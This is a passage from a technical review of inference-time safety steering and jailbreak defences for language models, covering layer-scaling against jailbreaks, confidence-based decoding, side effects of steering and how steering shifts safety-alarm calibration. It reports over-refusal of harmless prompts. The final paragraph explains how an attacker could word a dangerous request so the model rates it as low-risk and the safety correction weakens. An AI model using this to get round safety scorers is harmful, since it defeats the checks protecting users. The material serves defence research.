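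ω = 1 − β × C,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With β = 2, for instance, a control value of 0.3 shrinks the layer's contribution to 40%, and a value of 0.8 reverses it and leaves it at 60% of its size.

The average share of failed attacks across seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma 2 9B. All three models also refused fewer harmless prompts, and Llama ran at 94.3% of its original speed. Results on other models were more mixed. On Qwen3 14B, the share of failed attacks rose only from 72.7% to 79.1%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

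It is unclear why the method works so well. When Dang and colleagues allowed it to weaken the layer's contribution but not reverse it, only 41.7% of attacks on Llama failed, barely more than with no defence. They chose the layer partly by how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from GSM8K problems, but maths problems differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harm. They seem right to treat C as a control signal and not as a measure of harm.

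### Confidence as a guide to reasoning

*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to decide when to intervene in a model's mathematical reasoning. It defines confidence as the average of −log p over the *k* most likely tokens. Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With *k* = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, and three nearly equal probabilities give 1.10.

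When confidence is low compared with recent tokens, the system calculates a second set of logits from a damaged copy of the text, in which meaningless placeholders replace the tokens the model was most confident about. It then subtracts part of the second set:

final logits = (1 + α) × original logits − α × damaged logits.

Suppose two candidates have original logits of 2.0 and 1.8, damaged logits of 1.0 and 1.6, and α is 0.5. The final logits are 2.5 and 1.9, so in a choice between the two, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65. It gains because its score depended more on the text missing from the damaged copy.

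On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 73.75% to 78.75%, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 to 5 points in the other 11 combinations of three Qwen3 models and four competitions, although the researchers had tuned the settings on one competition.

The idea that low confidence signals bad reasoning comes from DeepConf, a 2025 method that filters reasoning traces instead of steering them. According to Tang and colleagues, it discards low-confidence traces during or after generation, which saves many tokens without reducing accuracy. It works with several traces for the same question, so discarding a good one does little harm if others reach the right answer. A streaming safety check usually has only one response, so stopping it by mistake does more harm.

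The gains in maths are not evidence of safety, because none of these problems calls for a refusal and the researchers did not test harmful requests. A model that is explaining how to make a poison may also be unsure of some steps, and the same correction could make its instructions more accurate.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can make text worse because it moves the model towards words it would rarely choose. In the couplet test, FUDGE raised the average perplexity, as measured by another language model, from 44.3 to 70.9. Poetic form is an unusually hard constraint, but safety steering can also make text worse. Zeng and colleagues' system answered a question about car theft with "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable", because the model had already begun to comply when steering turned the sentence into a refusal. On Vicuna-13B, though, the average quality rating for answers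 to harmless questions fell only slightly, from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5.

One remedy is to steer only when there is a sign of danger. Shen and colleagues found no fixed α that made the model both safe and useful, so they vary it by prompt. The reference level in TERM has a similar purpose. Without it, Llama refused 77.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% under the full method.

Steering also favors text that the scorer overrates, and a larger search makes this worse. Suppose all the candidates are equally safe, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. With eight candidates, the highest score will be about 0.14 too high on average. With 200, it will be about 0.27 too high.

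Mudgal and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem when selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. A length penalty fixed this but reduced the improvement. They also kept the KL divergence from the original model below 10, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. Long responses can reach this limit quickly. Choosing the best of *K* blocks adds at most log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K* to the divergence each time, or 1.20 for eight blocks. A 500-token response in blocks of 32 tokens needs 16 choices, so the upper bound on its total divergence is about 19.

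Steering also changes what the scores mean. In the three-candidate example, the prefix has a 45% chance of leading to a safe response if the original model continues without steering. If accurate steering continues to the end, the chance is close to 100%, so an alarm calibrated on unsteered text would stop many responses that would have ended up safe. An inaccurate scorer can cause the opposite error, where the alarm misses unsafe responses, because steering favours prefixes whose safety the scorer overestimates. An operator who combines steering with a stopping rule therefore has to calibrate the threshold on steered text.

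Tang and colleagues measured such a shift. After their intervention, average confidence rose from 18.89 to 18.98 for correct reasoning and fell from 15.25 to 14.70 for incorrect reasoning, which in this case made the two easier to tell apart. Mudgal and colleagues found that their value function also worked on a larger model without retraining, so a scorer can still work after at least some change in the text it scores.

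Neither result shows how well a safety scorer would work against an attacker trying to mislead it. Dang and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to their defence for future work. In Shen and colleagues' system, the initial rating is an obvious target. If an attacker words a dangerous request so that the model rates it 5 or lower, the correction falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which in the bleach example is enough for the answer to begin with "Yes".
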